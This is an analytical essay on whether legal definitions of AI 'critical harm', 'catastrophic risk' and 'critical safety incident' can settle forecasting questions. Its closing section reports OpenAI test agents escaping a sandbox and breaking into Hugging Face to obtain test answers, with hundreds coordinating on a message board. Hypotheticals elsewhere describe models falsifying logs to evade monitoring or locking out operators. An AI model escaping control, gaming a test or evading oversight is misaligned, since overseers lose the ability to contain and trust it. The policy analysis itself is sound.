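# Legal Definitions of AI Catastrophe and Serious Incidents as Criteria for Forecasting Questions

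## Why would a forecaster borrow a legal definition?

A forecasting question is a question about the future that people answer with a probability. Once the outcome is known, someone settles the question and the forecasters get their scores. The online platform Metaculus collects these probabilities from thousands of people and combines them into a community forecast. Artificial intelligence is one of its main subjects.

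Forecasting questions about whether AI will cause a disaster are hard to write well, because people disagree about what counts as a disaster and when AI counts as its cause. Lawmakers in the European Union and several American states have had to answer both questions for their own purposes. Their statutes now define terms such as "serious incident" and "catastrophic risk", and a forecaster can use these definitions instead of inventing new ones.

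### What a question needs

A forecasting question's resolution criteria are the written rules that decide its answer. Metaculus compares them to a legal contract because they fix in advance how the platform will score everyone who takes part. A law described only in the background section does not affect the result.

Many criteria also name a resolution source, the document, body or dataset that will serve as evidence. Forecasting stops on the closing date, and the platform expects to have its answer by the resolution date, which may fall much later. When all of this is clear, settling a question is routine. For example, one Metaculus question was whether the US unemployment rate would stay above 5 percent through November 2021. The rate dropped below 5 percent before then, so the question resolved No.

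Some questions close without a yes or no answer. Metaculus staff mark a question "Ambiguous" when nobody can establish what happened, and "Annulled" when the facts are clear enough but the question has failed, perhaps because an unstated assumption turned out to be false. The word annulment can cover both, since in either case nobody gets a score. This is done for fairness, because if two careful readers interpreted a question in different but equally reasonable ways, any answer would penalize one of them unfairly.

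The question "Will AI cause a catastrophe by 2030?" doesn't define its key term. Metaculus gives a question with the same fault, "When will the United States collapse?", as an example of a poor one. Suppose a new AI model wipes a trillion dollars off share prices in a week, but most of the loss is later recovered. Or suppose a chatbot gives a terrorist some help, of disputed value, with an attack that kills thirty people, or a hospital's dosing software kills sixty patients one at a time over two years before anyone notices the pattern. Each of these could be called a catastrophe, and people who agree on every fact will still disagree about the answer. "By 2030" is also unclear, since some readers will include the year 2030 and others will not.

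In July 2026, for example, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the EU's AI Act made this incident reportable. That claim is definite enough for other lawyers to check and dispute, whereas whether the break-in was a catastrophe depends on what each person considers a catastrophe.

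If a question doesn't define "catastrophe", the same forecast of the same events can score well or badly, depending on how the person who settles the question understands the word. One common measure, the Brier score, is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, with yes counted as one and no as zero, so lower is better. For scale, the Metaculus community forecast averaged 0.108 on questions that resolved in 2021. A forecaster who gave 80 percent scores 0.04 if the question is settled as yes and 0.64 if it is settled as no.

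### The laws on offer

California made the first American attempt when its legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) describes the bill's aim as preventing the use of models above a certain computing power to produce "critical harms", including cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. Governor Newsom vetoed it, but a year later he signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats SB 1047 as the stricter version of the same idea.

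New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act with "critical harm" as its central term, but the Act's vocabulary later changed. The governor negotiated an amendment with lawmakers (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026), and the amended text shares some key definitions with California's law (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In the summer of 2026, Illinois enacted a law modelled largely on those two, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three together a de facto national standard.

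The European Union's AI Act is older and much broader, and it also covers incidents that don't involve the most powerful models. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists the new deadlines that an amending regulation set this July.

| Law | Place | Key term | Status in early December 2026 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | European Union | Serious incident | In force; duties for high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | Mondaq |
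| SB 1047 | California | Critical harm | Never became law; the governor vetoed it on 29 September 2024 | Gluck |
| SB 53 | California | Catastrophic risk; critical safety incident | Signed 29 September 2025; in force since 1 January 2026 | Goodwin |
| RAISE Act, first version | New York | Critical harm | Signed 19 December 2025; an amendment replaced it before it took effect | Pozza and colleagues |
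| RAISE Act, current version | New York | Catastrophic risk; critical safety incident | Signed 27 March 2026; takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Pozza and colleagues |
| SB 315 | Illinois | Catastrophic risk | Signed 6 July 2026; takes effect on 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | Wilson Sonsini, Davis Wright Tremaine |

Of the American laws, only SB 53 binds anyone yet. Congress could still preempt all the state laws. It had not done so by 2 December 2026, when Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, described states acting without comprehensive federal legislation.

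### Words, numbers and findings

A forecaster who says "I'll use the definition in SB 53" might mean using the law's wording, using its numerical thresholds, or waiting for a decision from the authority that applies it. These produce very different questions.

Borrowing the words means copying the definition into the question's criteria and leaving someone at the platform to apply it. An example is *Will a "critical safety incident", as SB 53 defined that term on 1 December 2026, happen before 1 January 2030?* This question can resolve yes without any action by a regulator.

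A forecaster who borrows a legal definition gets wording that many people have already fought over in public. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute in a database of AI laws, dates the proposal to 7 January 2025 and the enactment to 29 September. In between, a group of academics whom Newsom had convened circulated a draft report on 18 March and published the final version, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models' *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), on 17 June. Its named reviewers include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and law professors from Stanford and New York University, and the legislature cited the report in the opening findings of SB 53. A forecaster working alone will not get that kind of review. Borrowing the definition also makes it harder for rivals to accuse the forecaster of rigging it, which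 is a worry when the person writing the question has strong views on the answer.

Legal definitions drafted in public can still be vague. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that when New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the first RAISE Act, she complained in an accompanying memorandum that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Someone also has to apply the definition, and Metaculus' *Question Writing* says the platform rejects any question that would take its staff more than about fifteen minutes to resolve, unless the question is important enough to justify the work. Lawyers could spend years arguing over whether a given model "materially" contributed to a death. For its most important questions, Metaculus can appoint a Resolution Council, an individual or group with authority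 to decide, but then forecasters are predicting the council's reading of the statute as well as the event.

A forecaster can also borrow only the numbers. SB 53 refers to harm to more than 50 people or more than one billion dollars of property damage, and a forecaster could use just the 50: *Will a single accident or attack in which an AI system played a decisive part kill more than 50 people before 1 January 2030?* The appeal is mostly familiarity. Any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but a forecaster who picks 50 can point to California's law when others would have preferred 40 or 100. Readers who follow AI policy will recognise the figure, and other forecasters are likely to choose it too, which makes their answers easier to compare. But the forecaster still has to explain and defend "played a decisive part", a phrase that doesn't come from the statute.

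A forecaster can also ask about findings, which are official announcements that somebody met the legal test, without borrowing the definition or the threshold. For example: *Will a California court rule before 1 January 2030 that a company broke SB 53 by failing to report a critical safety incident?* This takes minutes to settle, because the forecaster only has to check whether there was such a ruling. A judge decides the harder question of whether the company broke the law, and can hear witnesses, compel documents, and has no stake in how forecasters score.

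The drawback is that the outcome then depends on official confirmation, not just on the incident. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a question on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea did launch one, but the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which never came, so the question resolved No. Forecasters who had correctly predicted the launch did worse than those who had predicted No, even if the latter hadn't foreseen the missing confirmation.

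Polymarket's *Understanding Resolution Criteria* distinguishes markets that resolve only through a named source from those that rely on a consensus of credible reporting. Metaculus' *Question Checklist* distinguishes questions about what a source does from questions about what is actually true, and the platform assumes the second kind unless the question writer specifically stresses otherwise. So a forecaster who wants a question to depend on a legal finding has to say so in the criteria. "According to a California court" may not be enough, since staff could treat the court as one convenient way of learning the truth and look elsewhere if it did not rule.

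### What the laws are for

All three kinds of borrowing are awkward because legislators wrote these statutes to make companies do things, not to classify past events. Under SB 53, the largest developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and any developer of a frontier model must report a critical safety incident to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law?* describes the standard as "a duty of care that regulators and courts can evaluate". A company's lawyer reads the definitions to find out whether the client has a filing due.

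A legal definition can leave borderline cases unclear and still work for incident reporting. A developer who is unsure can file a report, and SB 53 lets the developer amend it when more information comes in. But a forecasting question has to resolve yes or no, and people will argue about the borderline cases.

The reporting duty also skews a question that relies on a court's finding. Suppose a frontier model causes a critical safety incident in 2028 and the developer reports it the next morning, as the law requires. There is then no failure to report for a court to rule on, so the court question above resolves No. It resolves Yes only if an incident occurs and the company breaks the law and is caught in time.

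The arguments that shaped these laws show the same priorities. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, and that smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He did not object to how the bill defined a catastrophe. Similarly, SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to advise the legislature every year, starting by 1 January 2027, on whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". This requirement does not cover "catastrophic risk", the definition a forecaster would most want someone to maintain.

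## What do the American laws count as critical harm or catastrophic risk?

The five American texts contain only two basic definitions. SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act define "critical harm", and SB 53, the current RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define "catastrophic risk" in almost identical words.

A critical harm is an event, such as an attack that kills people, whereas a catastrophic risk is a danger that can exist for years without anyone being hurt. A forecaster asking whether a catastrophe has happened under SB 53 therefore has to use another of the law's terms, "critical safety incident", which includes the harm that results when a catastrophic risk materializes.

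### Critical harm in SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) lists three specific kinds of critical harm and a catch-all category. In every case, an AI model that the bill covers must have "caused or materially enabled" the harm.

One kind of harm occurs when somebody creates or uses a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and mass casualties follow. Property damage alone isn't enough, so a radioactive device that closed a business district for a year but hurt few people would have to qualify under the catch-all.

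Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure count if they cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. This applies whether the model carries out the attack itself or gives a human attacker "precise instructions". The bill also covers a series of attacks that together reach the threshold.

The same thresholds apply to crimes by the model. It must act with "limited" human oversight and do something that would be a crime if a human did it. The bill covers any crime in California's Penal Code that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, which includes most serious crimes. It also covers soliciting or aiding such a crime.

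The catch-all covers "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity. It would have let a court count a disaster that nobody in 2024 had imagined, but it also means that no list of qualifying events could be complete.

The bill defines "critical infrastructure" and even "advanced persistent threat" (a skilled and well-funded attacker), but it does not define "mass casualties". The dollar figure is more precise, although the state would have raised it each year from 2026 in line with consumer prices.

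The bill also excludes harm from information a model provides if an ordinary person could reasonably have found that information elsewhere. When someone combines the model with other software, the harm counts only if the model materially added to that software's ability to cause it. The harm must also trace back to the developer creating, storing, using or releasing the model.

Finally, the bill covers only very large models, regardless of the developer's revenue. A model qualifies if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations and the computing cost more than $100 million. The bill also covers a model made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered one, if the fine-tuning takes at least 3 × 10^25 operations and costs more than $10 million. Copies and lightly modified versions count as "derivatives", and the bill treats harm from them like harm from the original.

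### The first RAISE Act

*New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* keeps SB 1047's causal phrase but replaces its vague casualty threshold with a number. Under the Act, a harm is critical if it kills or seriously injures at least 100 people, or if the "damages to rights in money or property" come to $1 billion or more.

Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* lists two ways the harm can come about. One is the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The other is conduct by a model with "no meaningful human intervention" that would be a crime under New York's Penal Code, again if the crime requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence. New York did not adopt SB 1047's catch-all or its separate category for cyberattacks.

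The Act also set a test for harm caused by a person using the model, such as a terrorist. The harm counted against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the person's act was a foreseeable result of those activities, and reasonable precautions could have prevented or reduced the harm. SB 1047's definition has no such test.

The Act's size thresholds for models, more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing, resemble California's. But the Act also covered smaller models made by "knowledge distillation", which means training a new model on the outputs of a larger one, if the computing for the new model cost more than $5 million. According to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*, the duties fell only on companies that had spent over $100 million on computing to train such models.

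### Catastrophic risk in SB 53

*California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model "will materially contribute to" a disaster that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys or damages more than $1 billion of property. Deaths and serious injuries seem to count together, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries would be enough.

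SB 53 requires all of this harm to come from a single incident, a condition that neither definition of critical harm contains. In the earlier example of the hospital's dosing software, a court might well find sixty separate incidents, which SB 53 would not count together. The software probably wouldn't be a frontier model anyway.

During the incident, the model must do one of three things:

- give "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
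- carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or its user.

Under SB 1047, a runaway model counted if it committed a crime or caused comparable harm. SB 53 newly lists escape from control as one of the ways a catastrophe can happen, whatever the model does afterwards, but the casualties or damage must still reach the threshold.

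SB 53 excludes information that is publicly available "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model, the Act's term for a general-purpose AI model. It keeps the exclusion for harm caused by other software without a material contribution from the model, and adds one for lawful activity by the federal government, but not by other governments. If the US military lawfully used a frontier model in a strike that killed 60 people, the strike would fall outside the definition, but a foreign army's strike with the same model might fall inside it. The Act also excludes losses of share value from property damage, so the trillion-dollar fall in share prices imagined earlier would not count.

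The Act's test for which models it covers is simpler than SB 1047's. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning, regardless of cost. Anyone who trains one, or begins to, is a frontier developer. A developer with revenue above $500 million is "large", which adds duties and exposes it to the Act's civil penalties, but the definition of catastrophic risk applies to small frontier developers too.

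The California law excludes distilled models unless their own training exceeds 10^26 operations. In its findings, the legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need another law.

SB 53 repeats its definition of catastrophic risk in the Labor Code's whistleblower protections, but replaces "frontier model" with "foundation model". The protections therefore also cover an employee of a frontier developer who reports such a risk from one of its smaller models. A forecasting question with only the phrase "as defined in SB 53" does not specify which definition applies, and the two could lead to different answers for an attack that involves a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations.

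### The copies in New York and Illinois

The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* repeals the text of the first RAISE Act and adopts California's definition, with the same thresholds, three types of conduct and exclusions as SB 53. Unlike California, New York limits the law to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities. The geographical limit will rarely matter, since most popular chatbots have users in New York.

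The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses the same definition. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the Act's main distinctive features are compulsory outside audits and stronger whistleblower reporting. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House.

The laws may treat government projects differently. New York and Illinois define a "person" as an individual or a nongovernmental organisation, and only a person can be a frontier developer. A national laboratory that trained a model itself would therefore not be a frontier developer in either state. SB 53 uses the word "person" without defining it.

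| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | RAISE Act, first version (replaced) | SB 53, current RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term | Critical harm | Critical harm | Catastrophic risk |
| Casualties | "Mass casualties", with no number | 100 or more people dead or seriously injured | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured |
| Damage | At least $500 million, for cyberattacks and crimes only | At least $1 billion | More than $1 billion, ignoring losses of share value |
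| Must be a single incident? | No | No | Yes |
| Weapons | Someone creates or uses a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | Same as SB 1047 | Model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing such a weapon |
| Cyberattacks | On critical infrastructure, by the model or with its precise instructions | Only as a crime by the model | Only without meaningful human oversight |
| Other crimes by the model | Any that require intent, recklessness or gross negligence; limited human oversight | Same crimes under New York law; no meaningful human intervention | Murder, assault, extortion or theft; no meaningful human oversight |
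| Escape from control | Not listed | Not listed | Listed |
| Catch-all | Yes | No | No |
| Causal link | Model "caused or materially enabled" the harm | Developer's use, storage or release of the model "caused or materially enabled" the harm | Developer's work with the model will "materially contribute to" the harm |
| Exclusions | Information an ordinary person could reasonably find; harm due to other software; harm unrelated to the developer's conduct | Acts of an intervening person, unless foreseeable, preventable and substantially due to the developer | Publicly available information; harm due to other software; lawful federal activity |
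| Models | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million; some fine-tuned models | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million; distilled models costing over $5 million | Over 10^26 operations, including later training |
| Developers | Whoever trained the model | Those that spent over $100 million on computing | Whoever trained or began to train the model; more duties above $500 million in revenue |
| Source | California Legislature | New York Legislature, Hunton, TechRepublic | California Legislature, New York State Senate, Illinois General Assembly |

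### Where the two definitions disagree

The most familiar difference is the number of people who must be harmed, which is lower for catastrophic risk than for New York's original critical harm. The definition of catastrophic risk is harder to meet in other respects, and it excludes some plausible disasters.

SB 1047 and SB 53 differ on criminals who use AI as a tool. Suppose a gang uses a frontier model to plan a ransomware attack that shuts down hospitals across California and causes $3 billion of damage. The model writes the code and explains how to deploy it, and the gang makes the decisions. SB 1047 covers this, because the model gave precise instructions for an attack on critical infrastructure. SB 53 does not, because it counts a cyberattack only if the model acted without meaningful human oversight. Weapons are the only area where SB 53 plainly covers a model that helps a human do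 harm.

The laws also differ on accidents. Suppose a frontier model running the valves at a chemical plant unsupervised takes a reckless shortcut and releases a gas that kills 120 people. If a human operator did this, it might be manslaughter. Both definitions of critical harm can cover that, since they include crimes of recklessness. SB 53 lists murder and assault but not manslaughter, and the model didn't escape anyone's control, because the plant had put it in charge of the valves. On a plain reading, the accident would not count under SB 53.

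Saying that a model has evaded its user's control because it ignored the plant's safety rules takes most of the meaning out of "evading". A lawyer could still make a respectable argument for that reading, because the legislature's findings mention catastrophic risks from "malfunctions" as well as malicious uses, and SB 53 requires courts to interpret it liberally.

The causal phrases also differ, although none of these texts defines "materially". To enable an attack, the term in SB 1047, is to make it possible or at least much easier, but a model can contribute to an attack, the term in SB 53, by helping less than that. If a trained chemist used a model to fix a fault in his process and saved a month, the model contributed to his attack, perhaps materially, but it is harder to say that the model enabled it. So SB 53 probably sets a lower bar for causation than SB 1047, even though it requires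 any help with weapons to be expert-level.

The exclusions for public information in SB 1047 and SB 53 can give opposite results. Suppose a smaller AI model, one below the computing threshold, would have provided the same recipe for a weapon. Under SB 1047, that model is a source "other than a covered model", so the information may have been publicly accessible and the harm may not count. Under SB 53, the alternative source can't be a foundation model of any size, so the smaller model's answer doesn't make the information publicly accessible. SB 53 also drops the reference to what an ordinary person could reasonably find, so a recipe in an obscure journal might be publicly accessible under SB 53 but not under SB 1047.

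### The four kinds of critical safety incident

The incidents that developers must report under SB 53 are closer to what a forecaster needs. The Act lists four:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, modifies them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and a thief who has them can run the model.
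2. Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. It doesn't count if this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

The severity required varies widely by type of incident. Stolen weights and loss of control must cause at least one death or bodily injury, and the injury doesn't have to be serious. Harm from a catastrophic risk must reach the Act's threshold for casualties or damage. Deception of the developer doesn't have to cause any harm.

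This matters for the question suggested earlier, on whether a critical safety incident as SB 53 defines it will happen before 2030. If a warehouse robot running on a frontier model stops obeying its operators and breaks a worker's wrist, the question resolves Yes if that counts as a loss of control. It also resolves Yes if a developer discovers that a model has been falsifying its logs to avoid monitoring during ordinary office work, provided that the behaviour demonstrates the required increase in risk. Some forecasters would assume that a "critical" incident has to be much worse than a broken wrist.

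The list is also narrower than its name suggests. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the world's most capable model and nobody was hurt, the theft would not be a critical safety incident. SB 1047's "artificial intelligence safety incident", by contrast, included the theft or escape of a model's weights, a serious failure of controls, and a model acting on its own rather than at a user's request. These counted even if nobody was harmed, as long as the incident demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

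SB 53's exclusions are part of its definition of catastrophic risk, so they do not apply to every kind of incident. For example, the fact that information was publicly available may mean that there was no catastrophic risk, and so no incident of harm from one, but it is no defence when loss of control of a model kills someone.

New York and Illinois copied the list word for word. They shortened the usual reporting deadline from California's 15 days to 72 hours, but the same events qualify. The whistleblower part of SB 53 has its own version of the list. There, the model can be any foundation model, and a theft of weights counts if it leads to any loss of property, however small.

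### A chemical attack that injures 60 people

Suppose that in 2028 a man with no training in chemistry asks a frontier model how to make a toxic gas. The developer is a large American company, the model took 3 × 10^26 operations and $400 million to train, and it is available in all three states. Over several weeks, the model corrects his mistakes as a professional chemist would, and similar advice is not publicly available. He releases the gas in a Sacramento shopping centre, seriously injuring 60 people but killing nobody, and the clean-up costs $20 million. To compare the texts, assume that SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act both became binding law.

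The attack is probably a critical harm under SB 1047. A man used a chemical weapon that a covered model materially enabled him to make, so the classification depends on whether 60 injured people are "mass casualties". Many emergency doctors would say yes, since they use the term for any event with more victims than local services can handle. A defence lawyer would point out that nobody died. The clean-up cost is irrelevant because the weapons category has no dollar threshold.

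Under the first RAISE Act, the attack is not a critical harm because it falls 40 victims short of the threshold and causes far less than $1 billion in damage.

Under SB 53, the attack is very likely a critical safety incident. More than 50 people were seriously injured in a single incident, and the model gave expert-level help with a chemical weapon. The remaining condition is that the risk was foreseeable and material before the attack. That should be easy to show, because SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess their models for catastrophic capabilities, and a company that had tested its model for help with chemical weapons could hardly claim that the risk was unforeseeable. The attack very likely also qualifies under the current RAISE Act and the Illinois law, even though it took place in California, because their definitions of an incident do not depend on where the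 victims are.

The answer under SB 53 relies entirely on the category for harm from a catastrophic risk. Nobody stole the model, it did what its user asked, and it didn't deceive its developer. Small changes to the facts can therefore reverse the result:

| Change to the story | SB 1047: critical harm? | First RAISE Act: critical harm? | SB 53, current RAISE Act and SB 315: critical safety incident? |
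|---|---|---|---|
| None: 60 people seriously injured | Probably | No | Yes |
| 45 seriously injured | Unclear | No | No |
| 110 seriously injured | Almost certainly | Yes, if the developer could have foreseen and prevented it | Yes |
| 60 hurt, but only 48 seriously | Unclear | No | No |
| 60 seriously injured, with a recipe that anyone could find online | No | No | No |
| One person slightly injured, by an attacker who stole the model's weights | No | No | Yes |

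Under current laws, an attacker who gasses 45 people with help from an ordinary chatbot account does not cause a critical safety incident, but one who burns a single person with help from a stolen copy of the same model does. This makes some sense for a regulator, who has good reason to hear about every stolen model that hurts somebody. But it ranks the two attacks in the wrong order for a forecaster who wants to know how much damage AI will do.

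## Why do these definitions make poor resolution criteria?

The odd ranking of those two chemical attacks comes from using a reporting rule to classify disasters. SB 53's wording has six more faults when used this way, and New York and Illinois copied nearly all of them with the definition. Short hypothetical cases show most of these faults, and a real case from July 2026 shows how they combine.

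### A risk is not an event

The question *Will a catastrophic risk, as defined in SB 53, occur before 1 January 2030?* could be resolved in two ways, because the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) uses the term for a danger, which may already exist. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported that in August 2026 OpenAI slowed work on its new model Astra over critical cyber risk. One resolver could treat that as an admission that a catastrophic risk exists and resolve the question Yes. Another could wait for a disaster with more than 50 victims, which is probably what the forecasters had in mind.

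The forecaster can avoid this by asking about a "critical safety incident" instead. But harm from a catastrophic risk still counts only if the risk was foreseeable. Suppose a frontier model handling an airline's maintenance shuts out its operators, and a plane crashes with 90 people on board. Developers have warned for years that models might evade human control, but nobody foresaw this particular failure in this system. SB 53 has no rule on how specific the foresight must be, so it is unclear whether the crash would count.

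Hindsight makes foreseeability harder to judge, because people tend to think after a disaster that it was predictable, while the developer's lawyers will insist that it wasn't. Many people worry most about disasters that surprise everybody, but those are the least likely to meet a definition that requires foreseeability.

### How much help is a material contribution?

SB 53 doesn't define "materially", and even a percentage might not settle how much help is enough. At a hearing of two California Assembly committees on 10 August 2026, Kyla Guru of Anthropic described a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used the company's model to spy on 30 organisations. She said the model did about 80 to 90 percent of the work (transcript in CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026).

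That unusually precise figure measures the model's share of the labour. If the group's own experts would have stolen the same files by hand three months later, the model mainly saved them time. If they would have given up without it, the theft depended on the model, which could have been true even if it did only 20 percent of the work. SB 53 doesn't specify whether to measure a contribution by the share of work done or by whether the outcome depended on it.

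Often there will be no figure. In late July 2026, intruders broke into roughly 30 water systems in Minnesota in one night, and intrusions across seven states followed the same pattern. Guru told the hearing that these were ordinary attacks with no known use of AI. A later witness, Gleason of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, also discussed the Minnesota attacks and cited an industry report that the adversary had used frontier models to study industrial control systems and plan damage to them. Both witnesses may be right, if the report was about other work by the same attackers. But anyone deciding that afternoon whether AI materially contributed to the water attacks could have quoted an expert for either answer.

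Thomas McClellan of the security company Palo Alto Networks said at the same hearing that it would be "very difficult" to identify which attacks came from a frontier model.

### Comparing the model with the library

To apply SB 53's exclusion for publicly available information to a real attack, someone has to know what information the attacker got from the model, search journals and websites for the same material, and judge how similar the two are.

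Suppose a model helps a man make a toxin that kills 55 people. He deletes the conversations, and the developer keeps its logs for only 30 days. Once the logs are gone, nobody can make the comparison. If he used an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run, the developer never had any logs. Gleason pointed out at the hearing that developers cannot observe how people use such models after release.

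Even if the conversations survive, the person settling the question is unlikely to see them. The police will want them as evidence, and nobody responsible would publish a detailed comparison of the model's advice with the open literature, because it would show the next attacker where to look. A developer that reports the attack to Cal OES must explain why it qualifies as a critical safety incident, but SB 53 doesn't require the developer to document a search of public sources.

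The exclusion is also unclear about text that AI has put on the web. If a chatbot wrote the public page where the recipe appears, a lawyer could argue that the source is the website, which counts as public, or the chatbot, which doesn't.

### The size of the model and the identity of the developer

If the man's model had instead taken 8 × 10^25 operations to train, the same 55 deaths would not count as a critical safety incident, because the model would fall below the 10^26 threshold.

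Smaller models also cause incidents. After the July break-in, Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 logs of its own tests and found three cases in which its models had got into the systems of real organisations. Guru told the hearing that one of the models involved was not a frontier model, and questioned whether the training threshold was still in the right place. She also said attackers now give the simpler steps of their work to less capable open-weight models and the rest to frontier models. Someone would then have to work out whether the covered or the uncovered model mattered.

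Politics did much to shape the limit. According to a California Assembly analysis, the bill's supporters narrowed it to address opposition, partly by excluding foundation models below the computing threshold. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, told a committee that the exclusion was consistent with SB 1047 (CalMatters transcript). Neither reason has much to do with how dangerous a particular model is.

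Outsiders may also be unable to check whether a model is above the limit, since they have to estimate how much computing the developer used. Under SB 53, when the Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions, it must consider whether parties other than the developer can verify who is covered.

SB 53's definition of a frontier developer also has a gap. Suppose one company trains an open-weight model with 9 × 10^25 operations, and a second company downloads it and adds 2 × 10^25 operations of further training. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the result seems to be a frontier model. But a frontier developer is a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing to reach the limit, and on a plain reading neither company qualifies. If this model helped to kill 200 people, the deaths might not count, because SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in terms of a frontier developer's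 activities.

### One incident or thirty

SB 53 requires the casualties or damage to arise from "a single incident" but doesn't define the term. Suppose a frontier model, acting without human oversight, attacks 30 companies over six weeks and does $40 million of damage to each. The $1.2 billion total passes the threshold if the whole campaign counts as one incident, but not if each attack counts separately.

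The attacks on the 30 companies could reasonably be called one incident or 30. One model pursued one goal with one set of tools, but the victims are unrelated, and each will have its own police report and insurance claim. If the model had instead corrupted a single software update that all 30 companies installed, most people would call it one incident, even though the victims and losses were the same. SB 1047 avoided this problem by covering a series of related attacks.

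The ambiguity matters even more when a forecaster counts incidents. Anthropic's three cases could be one incident, because a badly configured test environment caused all of them, or three, because the models entered three organisations.

### Nobody has to announce it

Cal OES must review the incident reports that developers send. It may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, and from 2027 it must produce an annual report of anonymised, aggregated information. The Attorney General can sue a large developer that fails to report. None of these provisions requires anyone to tell the public that a particular event was a critical safety incident.

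Suppose the runaway warehouse robot from the earlier example breaks a worker's wrist, the developer reports it on the tenth day, and an official agrees that the accident qualifies. Everyone has obeyed the law, but a forecaster has nothing to cite because neither the report nor the official's decision is public. The question about American unemployment was easy to settle partly because the government publishes that rate every month.

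### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had turned off some of the safeguards used in its public products and kept the models in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, describes how agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model escaped and broke into Hugging Face to obtain the answers to the test, apparently without being told to.

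A press account in the California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), the background paper for the August hearing, dates the agents' activity on the internet to 9–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and five days later OpenAI revealed that its models were responsible. The news site Mission Local reported that investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later found that around 1,200 agents had discovered a shared message board and 700 had joined the attack. John Lindsay of OpenAI told the hearing that the company had found no evidence of broad access to Hugging Face's customer data. None of these accounts mentions an injury.

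Arnold and Llerena conclude that three of the four kinds of critical safety incident do not apply, because those three require actual harm of a scale or type that did not occur.

**Stolen or altered weights.** Nobody was hurt, so it makes no difference whether the agents reached any frontier model's weights.

**Harm from a catastrophic risk.** The agents' conduct fits this category well. They carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and, by most accounts, evaded their developer's control. SB 53 lists both among its three kinds of conduct. But the consequences don't fit, because the threshold is more than $1 billion and Arnold and Llerena describe the monetary harm as limited. Stolen data could count toward the total, since SB 53 covers intangible property, but it would have to be extraordinarily valuable.

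Many people called the event a **loss of control**, and one expert quoted by Fortune (2026) said it should be a wake-up call to take loss of control seriously. But SB 53 counts a loss of control only if someone is hurt, a condition that late amendments added, according to the explainer *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. A forecaster who had copied the earlier draft would have had a strong case for Yes in July 2026, though it would still have been open to dispute. Lindsay told the hearing that loss of control has technical and legal meanings, and that one factor is whether the model was directed towards the objective it was given. The agents were trying to pass their test, which was arguably that objective.

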